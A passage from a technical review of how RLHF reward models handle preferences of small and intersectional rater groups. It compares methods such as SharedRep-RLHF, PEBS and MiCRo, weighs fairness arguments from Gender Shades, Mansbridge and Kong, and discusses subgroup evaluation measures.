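Suppose directness is the only feature, and each comparison is between a direct answer and an indirect one. Raters in general give directness a weight of 0.4, so they choose the direct answer 60% of the time. One group's ethnicity and gender each add 0.1, which predicts a weight of 0.6, or 65%. But the group's members choose the direct answer only 40% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of −0.41. If interaction terms have a standard deviation of 0.5, training adds a penalty of $c^2/(2 \times 0.5^2)$ to the usual loss, where $c$ is the group's interaction term. The table shows the result, treating the other terms as known.

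| Comparisons from the group | Weight from group's data alone (95% interval) | Mixed-effects weight | Predicted share choosing the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.41 (−2.2 to 1.4) | 0.36 | 59% |
| 50 | −0.41 (−1.0 to 0.2) | −0.16 | 46% |
| 500 | −0.41 (−0.6 to −0.2) | −0.37 | 41% |

With five comparisons, the model still predicts that the group prefers direct answers. It takes about 24 independent comparisons to bring the prediction to an even split, and more to reverse it. If the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ is 0.2, 500 comparisons from five people carry only about as much information as 24 independent ones, so the model also needs a term for each person.

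*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), a guide to statistical software, describes a Bradley–Terry model in which each person has a separate deviation for every item. This works for a fixed list of items, such as brands, but a chatbot's answers are new each time, so a reward model has to attach the deviations to features of the answers instead.

Real reward models also have far more than one feature. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. Each comparison measures only one direction in this feature space, the difference between the two answers' features. Five comparisons therefore leave at least 4,091 of the 4,096 directions unmeasured, and in those directions the model can only use the sum of the separate effects.

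None of the methods discussed below uses crossed terms for ethnicity and gender, but a method described by Liu and colleagues comes close. It computes a score as $v^\top \Theta\, \phi$, where $v$ is a list of facts about the rater and $\Theta$ is a matrix that converts them into feature weights. If $v$ had entries for each ethnicity, each gender and each combination, the score would have the same four parts as the formula above. The method limits the matrix to a few underlying patterns of preference instead of pulling each term towards zero.

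A simpler approach gives each rater a reliability parameter that multiplies the score gap. Unlike a constant added to both scores, a multiplier does not cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. But if the parameter cannot be negative, members of a group that usually prefers the opposite answer will get a value of zero, and the model will treat their choices as random. A developer could then mistake a minority preference for careless work.

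### Shared features and separate weights

*SharedRep-RLHF* reduces the number of weights to learn for each group. It multiplies a shared matrix $B$ by a short list of group weights:

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

Each of the $K$ columns of $B$ describes a trait, such as a taste for short answers, in terms of the language model's features. The list $w_u$ gives group $u$'s mixture of these traits, as positive weights that add up to 1. The method estimates the traits from all groups' comparisons and gives each group its own mixture. In practice, it adds a shared layer on top of a language model, followed by one output per group. It then applies the max-min objective to the group scores.

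Two experiments compared this with Chakraborty and colleagues' method, which fits a separate reward model to each group. In the first, a small language model wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity, so both groups valued brevity. In the second, a language model solved school maths problems. Both groups gave 20% of their score to a correct answer, but the majority gave the other 80% to brevity and the minority gave it to detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score after training.

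| Minority's share | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true scores, which real developers don't have, gave the minority 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on maths. On film reviews, sharing traits helped at every minority share, and with a 1% minority it closed almost half the gap to the result with true scores. On maths, it helped at minority shares up to 10%, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%.

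Statisticians would explain this pattern as a trade-off between bias and variance:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A separate model has little bias but a high variance when the group has few comparisons. Sharing data lowers the variance but biases the group's estimates towards the majority's preferences. In the example with directness, a separate estimate from $n$ comparisons has a variance of about $4.2/n$. Ignoring the interaction altogether gives a typical group a squared bias of 0.25, so the separate estimate becomes more accurate at about 17 comparisons. If interactions were half as large, this would take about 67 comparisons. By the same reasoning, a separate model should become more accurate after fewer comparisons on maths, where the groups wanted opposite things in 80% of their score, than on film reviews, where their tastes overlapped more.

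The maths results are too erratic to confirm this. The separate models did better with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, and the shared model got slightly worse as the minority's data grew. Neither result follows from bias and variance. The published margins of error are about 0.002 to 0.004, much smaller than these swings, so they probably do not include the variation from retraining the models.

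Both experiments also used only two simulated groups that did not overlap, so they do not show how the method would treat South Asian women, who share some preferences with other women and some with South Asian men. One possible extension is to build the mixture $w_u$ from ethnicity, gender and interaction terms. With 16 traits, as in the maths experiment, each group's interaction term would have 16 numbers instead of thousands.

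### Can a group with no data have an accurate model?

*SharedRep-RLHF* also offers a mathematical guarantee. When each group has a separate model, the limit on the error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

apart from a small term that prevents overfitting. Here $d$ is the number of features, $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The paper states that sharing replaces $N_u$ with $N$, the number of comparisons from all groups together. For a 1% minority, the limit would be ten times lower.

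The stated limit cannot be right for very small groups, because it would approach zero as the other groups' data grew. If a group supplies no comparisons, its mixture $w_u$ does not appear in the training objective, so every mixture fits the data equally well. More comparisons from other people can make the traits more accurate, but they cannot show which traits this group values.

The gap in the proof seems to be a step that treats all groups as having the same error. The preceding steps bound the average squared error over all comparisons, and a 1% minority has only 1% of the weight in that average. Its own squared error could be up to 100 times the bound, which brings back the dependence on $N_u$.

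A second reason for doubt is that, with at least as many traits as groups, the formula allows each group to have its own trait, with a weight of 1. The best fit to the data is then the same as that of separate models for each group on the same features. Both experiments met this condition, with two groups and either two or 16 traits. The improvement there probably came from the training process, for example because training stopped before reaching the best fit, leaving the minority's scores closer to the majority's. Sharing would reduce what has to be estimated from each group's data only if there were fewer traits than groups, for instance five traits for 30 groups.

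The mistake also affects how cautious the method is. The method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each group's score before finding the lowest, but the allowance depends on $N$ and is the same for every group, whether the group has ten comparisons or 10,000.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give a more believable guarantee for a similar model, in which each person has separate weights on $k$ shared features. The shortfall is the difference between the average score a person could get from a target model, such as the best one for them, and the score they actually get. For linear features, leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit is

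$$\text{shortfall}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{d\,k^2}{N_{\text{all}}} + \frac{k^2}{N_{\text{own}}}$$

Comparisons from anyone reduce the first term, but only the person's own comparisons reduce the second. Park and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can make the shortfall smaller than a multiple of $\sqrt{k/N_{\text{own}}}$. Sharing can leave only a handful of weights, rather than thousands, to learn from a small group's data, but the group still has to supply enough data to estimate them.

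The guarantee assumes that people's preferences spread fairly evenly over all the shared features. This assumption holds less well when a feature matters only to a tiny minority, because almost nobody's choices reveal it.

### Adjusting the scale for each rater

Raj's PEBS shares data between individual raters instead of groups. It uses scores from 0 to 100, in which a rater's generosity does not cancel. The method has four steps:

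1. Train one pooled reward model on everybody's comparisons.
2. Fit each rater's line, $\alpha r + \beta$, by ordinary least squares, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\alpha$ the slope and $\beta$ the offset.
3. Estimate how much slopes and offsets truly vary between people, by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted values.
4. Pull each rater's slope and offset towards the overall average with the partial-pooling formula.

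Steps 2 to 4 do not require retraining the reward model. Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM who had each given at least six scores, and predicted scores that had not been used to fit the lines.

| Correction | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

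The full method reduced the error by 8.6% (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%) compared with a single line shared by all raters. Most of that reduction came from giving each rater their own line. Pulling these lines towards the average reduced the error by another 0.40 points and helped most for people with few scores. With the full method, personal lines beat the shared line once each person had at least five scores. Without step 4, they needed 20. With about three scores per person, even the full method did worse than the shared line.

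Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for adjusting only the slopes. Adjusting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. PEBS mainly estimates how generously each person rates, which cancels out when two answers are compared for the same person.

Raj also proves that the adjustment never changes which answer ranks higher, provided the slope is positive:

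$$(\alpha r_A + \beta) - (\alpha r_B + \beta) = \alpha\,(r_A - r_B)$$

One person in 1,394 had a slightly negative slope. The model predicted 68.3% of comparisons correctly both with and without personal lines.

This is a severe limit for a minority that prefers different answers. In the earlier example, the pooled reward model scored A above B by 0.55, while the minority chose A only 5% of the time. A positive slope can at best shrink that gap almost to zero, which predicts that the minority chooses A about half the time. A negative slope would put B first, but it would also reverse the ranking of every other pair of answers. Someone who agrees with the majority about most things but disagrees about remarks aimed at their own group would have a positive slope, so the model would still rank those remarks as the majority does.

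PEBS is useful for a different problem, which is that people use rating scales differently. If one group scores everything ten points lower than another, a developer who compares raw satisfaction scores may conclude that the model serves the first group badly. Adjusting for each person's scale would remove that difference, but it would also remove it if the group really were less satisfied with everything, because the scores would look the same in both cases.

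The full method made predictions worse for about 28% of raters. When unusual preferences matter, Raj recommends checking how the method affects minority raters.

A related method adjusts the scale of the scores while tuning the language model. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes several answers to a question, and those that score above the batch's average are reinforced. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each answer's score with the past average for the user's cluster. If one cluster usually gives scores near 0.8 and another near 0.3, an answer scoring 0.5 counts as poor for the first and good for the second. In a test where the model had to pick a user's next film from four candidates, this raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%.

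Their formula multiplies GRPO's values by a positive number and adds a constant, both the same for every answer in the batch. As with PEBS, this keeps the answers in the same order, so the method cannot add a preference that the reward scores lack. But it can change how strongly each user's answers affect training.

### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Group terms require a developer to know each rater's characteristics. Where that information is missing, several methods try to infer types of rater from their choices. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that the population contains $K$ hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and lets the mix of groups vary with the question:

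$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{k,A} - r_{k,B})}}$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the weight of group $k$ for question $x$. Weighting by question makes sense for preferences that matter only on some subjects, but the weights depend only on the question, so two raters who disagree about it get the same weights.

How much any such method can find depends on whether the data link a person's choices. Without that link, two firm camps look the same as people choosing at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, people who have no preference but must pick an answer, which developers can detect by letting raters say "no preference". They also derive a simple formula for measuring lasting disagreement by asking the same raters twice:

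$$P(\text{two raters disagree}) - P(\text{a rater gives two different answers}) = \frac{V}{2}$$

$V$ is the variance between people in how much they prefer A or B, on a scale from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). In the example with a 10% minority, two raters disagree 46% of the time and one rater asked twice gives different answers 39% of the time, so $V$ is about 0.15.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, makes the stronger claim that developers need rankings of three or more answers to identify types of rater. This requirement seems too strict if each person makes many comparisons and the data record who made them, because repeated choices then show at least how much people consistently disagree.

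Saravanan and colleagues suggest using $V$ to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise or to personalise the model. This worked well in their simulations with a cut-off of 0.15, but that cut-off is too high to detect small minorities. If a minority with share $s$ always chose B and everybody else always chose A, $V$ would be $4s(1-s)$. This is below 0.15 for any minority smaller than about 4%, so the rule would classify a firm and unanimous preference as noise.

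Clustering raters by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues use a version that maximises the total probability of everybody's choices. Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 comparisons between answers of types A and B. Ten of them choose A 5% of the time. Half of the others choose A 80% of the time and half choose it 60% of the time. With two clusters, the best fit separates the 80% group from the 60% group and puts the ten people in with the 60% group. The model then predicts that the ten choose A 59% of the time.

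If the two large camps were closer together, at 75% and 65%, putting the ten people in their own cluster would give the better fit. A minority is therefore separated when it differs sharply and the majority is fairly uniform. Otherwise, a mild difference among many people can outweigh a strong difference among a few. A third cluster could separate the minority in the first example, but the developer would not know in advance that three were enough.

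Park and colleagues show that adding clusters reduces bias but leaves less data for each one, which increases the error from small samples. Their guarantee applies to the total shortfall over all people, which can be small even when ten people in 1,000 are badly served.

The clusters in Wang and colleagues' experiments came from users' profiles, their past music choices or, for book reviews, the star rating. Such clusters need not correspond to any demographic group, so members of a small intersectional group could be scattered across several clusters, each with a different majority.

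### Adapting to one person from a few examples

A developer can include a few of a person's past choices in the reward model's input instead of assigning the person to a type. The model then predicts that person's next choice without retraining. This is called in-context learning, which also lets a chatbot follow a pattern from examples in a prompt.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple version of this fails for some people even with unlimited examples. Their model is a single layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It averages a person's choices, then converts the average into feature weights with a fixed multiplication learned from the training population. It fails because the average does not grow in proportion to the strength of a preference.

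If the two answers differ by 1 in a single feature, a person who gives that feature a weight of $\theta$ has an average choice of $\tanh(\theta/2)$ on the scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a weight of 3. A multiplier that is right for the person with a weight of 1 gives the other person a weight of 1.96 instead of 3. The model then predicts that the second person chooses the favoured answer 88% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. With several features, the distortion can also change which answer the model predicts. Training fits the multiplier to the whole population, so a small minority with unusually strong preferences has little influence on it.

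Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to new people from binary choices alone is impossible, even with more expressive models. Their proof does not support such a broad claim, because the failure comes from the fixed multiplication, not the choices. Given enough varied comparisons from one person, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's weights.

Recording how long each choice takes can help a reward model estimate how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. This improved predictions on simulated data and on records of human decisions. But it could introduce a new bias, because someone reading in a second language may take longer over every choice, and the model could treat slow reading as a sign of weak preferences.

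*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) addresses a different problem, the uncertainty that remains when a model has only a few examples. Its reward model gives a distribution, rather than a single figure, for the chance that a person prefers response A to response B. The distribution can show whether a prediction of 50% means that the person is probably indifferent or that the model has too little information. A developer could use this to decide when to ask a person for more examples. But the model learns how uncertain to be from its training data, so it may be overconfident about people unlike those in the data.

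Whichever model a developer uses, the examples have to include questions on which the person differs from the majority. Suppose someone disagrees with most people only about remarks concerning their own group, and these make up 5% of questions. Five random examples would miss all of these questions 77% of the time, and 20 would miss them all 36% of the time. The model would then have no evidence that this person disagrees with the majority. Asking each new user a few questions known to divide raters would reveal more than a longer random sample, but the developer first has to find out where small groups disagree with the majority.

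## The fairness case for evaluating by subgroup, and the objections

Finding out where small groups disagree with the majority costs money, and acting on the findings may leave other users worse off. Whether a developer owes small groups that effort is a moral question. The arguments that it does are based on hidden harm, special knowledge and a right to be counted, and each requires a different kind of evaluation.

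### Harm that an average hides

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows how often each program was wrong.

| | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Everyone |
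|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 12.1% |

For IBM's program, adding the separate effects of gender and skin type predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker-skinned women. The actual rate was about 16 points higher, and this difference is the interaction effect. Darker-skinned women appeared in 21% of the photographs but accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors. Two widely used test sets would have hidden much of this disparity, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

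*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. This contrast suggests that publicity led to the improvement, but five companies are too few to prove it.

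The overall error rates of the three named companies also fell, by 6 to 8 points. A face classifier can improve for one group without getting worse for another, because each photograph has a label that counts as correct. It is harder to improve a preference model for every group, since two groups may want opposite answers to the same question. *Gender Shades* therefore strongly supports measuring groups separately, but it gives little guidance on whose preference a model should follow.

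To find harm concentrated in one intersectional group, an evaluation has to report each group's results separately and include the questions on which the model is most likely to fail that group. If a group makes up 2% of users and the model's failure rate for it rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises by only 0.8 points. Buolamwini and Gebru's sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to estimate an error rate to within six points, but few intersectional groups of raters are that large.

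### Special knowledge and the right to be counted

People exposed to a harm may recognise it when others do not. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, connects this with standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their social position. Coyne concludes that a wide range of raters matters more for spotting harms than proportional representation does.

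In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political theorist Mansbridge (1999) makes a similar point about parliaments. When representatives try to understand an issue, every group with relevant knowledge needs at least one person who can speak for it. Left-handed people, for instance, should be represented in discussions of how surgical instruments are designed. In practice, Mansbridge recommends more than one representative for a disadvantaged group, mainly because its members disagree among themselves and nobody can predict what will matter in a debate.

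Raters usually work alone and software counts their answers, so one rater's insight has no effect unless somebody reads it. An evaluation that relies on special knowledge therefore has to collect reasons as well as labels, and someone has to follow up unusual objections before combining the labels. Extra raters also help. If each member of a group has a 30% chance of noticing an allusion, one member will probably miss it, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will notice it.

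People who live with a system's decisions may also have a claim to be counted, even if they have no special knowledge. Mansbridge argues that when interests conflict, each group should have power in proportion to its numbers. That supports selecting raters at random and weighting their responses to match the population, although a small group can still be outvoted.

Mansbridge thinks a legitimate decision requires more than proportional votes. Minorities also need strong protection for their rights, and either a share of power or shifting alliances that let the losers on one issue win on another. An evaluation can check for such shifts by recording how often each group loses across all disputed questions. A group that loses half of them is in much the same position as most voters, but if it loses 19 out of 20, counting its votes has made almost no difference.

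### Why the developer asked

The weight a small group's dissent deserves depends on why the developer consulted raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers because its members represent the public.

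Suppose 100 raters judge whether a reply is insulting, and only the five from one intersectional group say it is. The table applies Coyne's distinctions to this case.

| Role of the raters | What the five objections amount to | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | An error, if the designers disagree | Compare the objections with the guidelines |
| Evidence about a fact | Possibly knowledge that the other 95 lack | Ask the five what they noticed |
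| Evidence about a community's views | An objection from 5% of raters and from everyone in one group | Report both figures |
| Authority | Five votes against 95 | Apply a voting rule, including any protection for minorities |

Developers have used raters in different roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That filter makes sense if raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, but if they are there to show what the public thinks, it removes people from small groups for having unusual views. In a 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classes as gathering evidence.

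Coyne recommends a separate rating process for each quality a developer wants. Designers can use their own judgement to settle a chatbot's tone, but they need factual evidence to decide whether a medication dose is right and evidence about community standards to decide whether a word is offensive. For political controversies, such as whether a model should take a position on a disputed election, Coyne favours giving a representative group real authority. Coyne blames some of the neglect of minority preferences on developers who discard outliers in tasks where the outliers' views are part of what the developers need to learn.

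This framework clarifies the choice but leaves some of the hardest questions open. Whether a remark about Indigenous women breaks community standards depends on which community is meant, the whole country or Indigenous women. Coyne says group weights may be appropriate when raters supply evidence or hold authority, but does not say how large they should be.

Raters also rarely have real authority. The company recruits them, writes their instructions and can stop listening to them. Paid raters are also seldom a random sample of the public. Coyne warns that a company may claim to defer to its raters while keeping control, which shifts the blame for harmful output to them.

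### Where to stop dividing

Evaluating by subgroup requires researchers to decide where to stop dividing people into groups. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, presents this as a dilemma. If researchers keep dividing, they end up comparing individuals. If they stop earlier, they have to choose which groups to protect, and others can call their choice arbitrary.

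Some researchers stop dividing people into smaller subgroups when there is too little data. Kong objects that a group may be missing from the data because of the discrimination the researchers want to detect. Her example is an airport body scanner whose operator must press a button for "male" or "female". The nonbinary writer Sasha Costanza-Chock sets off the alarm whichever button is pressed. Comparing false alarms by gender would not reveal the problem, because the machine has no category for the people it affects.

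The best reply is Gasdaglis and Madva's *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, which treats intersectionality as a guide to inquiry rather than a theory about which groups exist. On this view, researchers should always look for ways social categories combine, in order to reveal and resist injustice, but whether a particular combination matters is an empirical question.

Counting someone's disadvantages does not reliably show in advance who will be worst off in a given setting. In the United States in 2013, white women earned 78% as much as white men, and Black men earned 75%. If the two gaps simply added together, Black women would have earned 53%, but they earned 64%. In a hiring experiment, participants suggested lower salaries for a straight Black man and a gay white man than for a straight white man, but not for a gay Black man.

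A developer can start with combinations that history, complaints or a pilot study give some reason to examine, divide them further where a difference appears, and stop when another division would not change any decision. Mansbridge gives a similar answer to critics who asked sarcastically whether redheads and left-handers need representatives too. She says they do when they know something relevant or when their interests conflict with other people's. Hair colour is irrelevant to most questions put to a chatbot, but it might matter for advice about sunburn.

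Somebody still has to judge which groups are relevant, and may overlook one. Letting raters describe themselves in their own words and reading user complaints would catch some omissions. A developer who stops because a group has too few raters should also say so. Himmelreich and colleagues approach the same dilemma by setting out criteria that a fairness measure should meet.

### Stereotypes and privacy

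Sorting people into categories can suggest that everyone in a category is alike. Mansbridge considers this the most serious drawback of choosing representatives by identity. Insisting that only women can represent women implies that all women share some essential quality, and it tends to present the concerns of the group's dominant members as everyone's. Feminists who appealed to "sisterhood" often described the lives of white middle-class women. The problem also arises in smaller categories, as when some Black feminist writers described Black women as having a single standpoint.

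Refusing to use categories is also risky. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, which introduces a set of essays on Mansbridge's argument, contrasts the danger of treating women as all alike with the danger of reinforcing men's dominance. Mansbridge proposes giving historical reasons for singling out a group, such as past exclusion from voting, and representing the disagreements within it. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), she adds that the effort people put into such representation should vary with the need for it.

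An evaluation can follow this advice by publishing the spread of answers within each group. "Fourteen of 20 Black women objected" is more accurate than "Black women find this offensive", and it shows that six did not object. This is especially important because the labelling studies found that identity poorly predicts what any one person thinks.

Privacy is a more practical worry. Evaluating by subgroup requires sensitive facts about raters who agree to take part, but not about every user. Not collecting these facts also protects people less than it seems to, because software can infer health conditions, political views or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences, as Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. A company that never asks about identity may therefore still treat groups differently, and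 will find it much harder to notice.

In some places, such as countries where homosexuality is a crime, the objection should outweigh the case for evaluating by subgroup, because a leaked list of gay raters could do far more damage than a biased chatbot. A trusted outside organisation might collect the ratings and give the developer only totals. If no such organisation exists, the developer should do without the subgroup figure.

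### Whether equal scores are just

Kong also argues that equal results between groups can be unjust. She imagines a graduate programme in philosophy with applications from 30 white men and three Black women. Admitting one in three applicants from each group would bring in ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the existing imbalance. By one 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a doctorate in philosophy in the United States. Kong thinks fairness may require admitting two or even all three of the Black applicants.

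Kong's broader complaint is that researchers compare combinations of attributes and neglect the racism and sexism that make those attributes matter. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of the field, takes up the same point. Kong distinguishes weak fairness, which means removing bias from an existing system, from strong fairness, which means using the system to make society fairer. For example, a program that predicts reoffending might be equally accurate for every group and still serve mainly to keep people in prison. A program that was fair in the strong sense might help them avoid reoffending.

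The admissions example only partly applies to chatbots. University places are scarce, whereas a chatbot can give one person a better answer without turning anyone else away. Kong's concern about what researchers choose to measure applies better. For example, forced comparisons leave raters no way to reject both answers or the product itself.

Equal satisfaction can also have bad causes. One group may expect little, or a developer may have closed the gap by making the model worse for everyone else. For example, satisfaction rates of 90% and 70% become equal if the first falls to 70%. An evaluation should therefore report each group's satisfaction rate as well as the gap, and let raters reject every answer.

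Kong accepts that reducing gaps between intersectional groups is a step forward. Her strong fairness is a set of guiding questions, such as how an algorithm perpetuates racism and sexism, so a developer could not use it alone to decide which of two models is fairer. She proposes that researchers work out remedies with the people affected. Group scores can help show where that work is needed.

### Preferences that deserve no deference

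Small groups can be wrong or cruel. Some people want a model to confirm a conspiracy theory or insult another minority. Even Mansbridge, who argues for including more perspectives, thinks the choice of representatives should work to some extent against useless or harmful views.

Developers need not satisfy every preference they measure. A useful test is whether the preference concerns how the model treats the people who hold it or how it treats others. A group has a strong claim to be heard about remarks aimed at its own members, and a much weaker one when it wants to hear insults about other people. The same test applies to majorities. Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist beliefs were less offended by anti-Black posts, and that judgement would deserve no more respect if most raters shared it.

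A developer could label any inconvenient dissent as harmful. To guard against this, developers can publish which kinds of preference they will overrule, and why, before they see which groups hold those preferences.

### Personalisation instead of groups

Gârbacea would avoid much of this argument by adapting models to individuals. She argues in a position paper that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and the split is also 60/40 on formality and on detail. If these preferences are independent, only 22% of people share the majority preference on all three, and 6% share it on none.

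Personalisation doesn't require demographic categories or a decision about how finely to divide them. A South Asian woman who disagrees with most other South Asian women can still get the answers she wants. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. Such benchmarks use tasks where knowing the user helps, so the gains in everyday use may be smaller.

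A model that learns a person's values and weaknesses can manipulate that person or repeat their existing beliefs back to them. It also holds more intimate information than a survey of raters would need. Gârbacea acknowledges these risks but replies that pooled models influence people too, by making them more alike. She cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The finding supports her worry about uniformity, but it does not show that pooling preferences caused the increase.

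Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits. Tone, length, format and technical level can vary freely, while sensitive or value-laden subjects need safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to third parties stay the same for everyone. She leaves the exact limits to "transparent deliberation" and to procedures that people can contest.

Those shared limits bring back the problem of small groups. Suppose a user enjoys demeaning jokes about Indigenous women. A personal reward model would score the jokes highly, and the women are not part of the conversation. A shared rule has to determine whether the jokes count as harm to third parties. To set that rule fairly, a developer has to ask Indigenous women and decide how much weight to give their answers. If the developer uses an ordinary vote, the women will probably lose.

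A personalised model still gives new users default behaviour, probably learned from pooled data, and people with unusual preferences have to correct it more often. Checking whether the model adapts as well to them as to everyone else requires evaluation by subgroup.

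## Testing how well a model serves each small group

An evaluation by subgroup should reach a conclusion, such as that a reward model serves Indigenous women about as well as it serves everyone else. When a group has few raters, that conclusion depends heavily on what the developer measures and assumes by default.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of a group's comparisons in which the reward model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. The developer should calculate it using only raters whose choices were left out of training, because the model may have memorised the choices it was trained on.

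No model can agree with every choice a group's members make if the members disagree with one another. If they split 80 to 20 on every comparison, the best possible model agrees with 80% of their choices. Two members chosen at random agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a developer can have several members judge the same answers and use their rate of agreement to estimate the 80% ceiling. A model that agrees with 75% of the members' choices is close to the best possible for this group, but the same rate would be poor for a group whose members nearly always agree.

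Sutariya and Petersen found a similar problem in a model that detects malignant skin lesions. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. They found no significant differences when they used a measure that does not depend on how common malignant lesions are.

When raters score answers instead of choosing between them, comparing averages can mislead, because a group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as a group that always gives 3. Comparing whole distributions of ratings, as Occhipinti and colleagues did, avoids this.

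The usual definition of fairness requires every group's rate to be within some fixed distance of the overall rate. For a group with a single comparison, the measured rate can only be 0% or 100%. Suppose a reward model agrees with every group exactly 80% of the time, and a developer investigates any group whose measured rate is more than 5 points below that. With 20 independent comparisons per group, each group has a 20% chance of being flagged by mistake. If a group's true rate were 70%, the developer would miss it 42% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons per group, both errors almost disappear.

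### Weighting the gap by the group's share

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed a measure that remains stable when groups are small. They wanted to catch models that look fair for each characteristic but not for combinations, such as one that approves only Black men and white women. Their rule for each group $g$ is

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma$$

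where $\alpha$ is the group's share of the population, $\beta$ is the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is a limit that the auditor chooses.

Multiplying by the group's share $\alpha$ limits the sampling error. In a sample of $n$ people, the group has about $\alpha n$ members, so the standard error of its rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. Multiplying by $\alpha$ makes the error proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, which is smallest for the smallest groups. An auditor can therefore estimate the product accurately for a very long list of groups. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the rule lets an auditor ignore small groups, and regard this as statistically necessary.

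Long lists of groups are also hard to check computationally. Kearns and colleagues show that checking every combination of protected characteristics is equivalent to predicting the model's decisions from those characteristics alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the characteristics they rely on point to a group that the model treats differently. No efficient method is sure to find such a group in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods worked on crime data with 18 protected characteristics. The list of groups has to be fixed in advance, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong.

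Himmelreich and colleagues object that the measure lowers the standard for small groups, because it allows a group a tenth the size of another to have a gap ten times as large. With a limit of 0.01, groups below 1% of the population have no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is below the limit.

They also argue that it gives developers a reason to avoid collecting data. In an example adapted from theirs, a model is right 85% of the time overall and 15% of the time for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the accuracy gap times the group's share is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, so the model passes a test with an upper limit of 0.01. If the developer collects more data from the group and its share rises to 2%, the result becomes 0.014 and the model fails, although it treats the group no worse than before. Himmelreich and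 colleagues tested this by adding members of small groups to several datasets. In two of the four they describe in detail, the measured unfairness rose for every small group, and in the other two it rose at least at first for nearly all of them.

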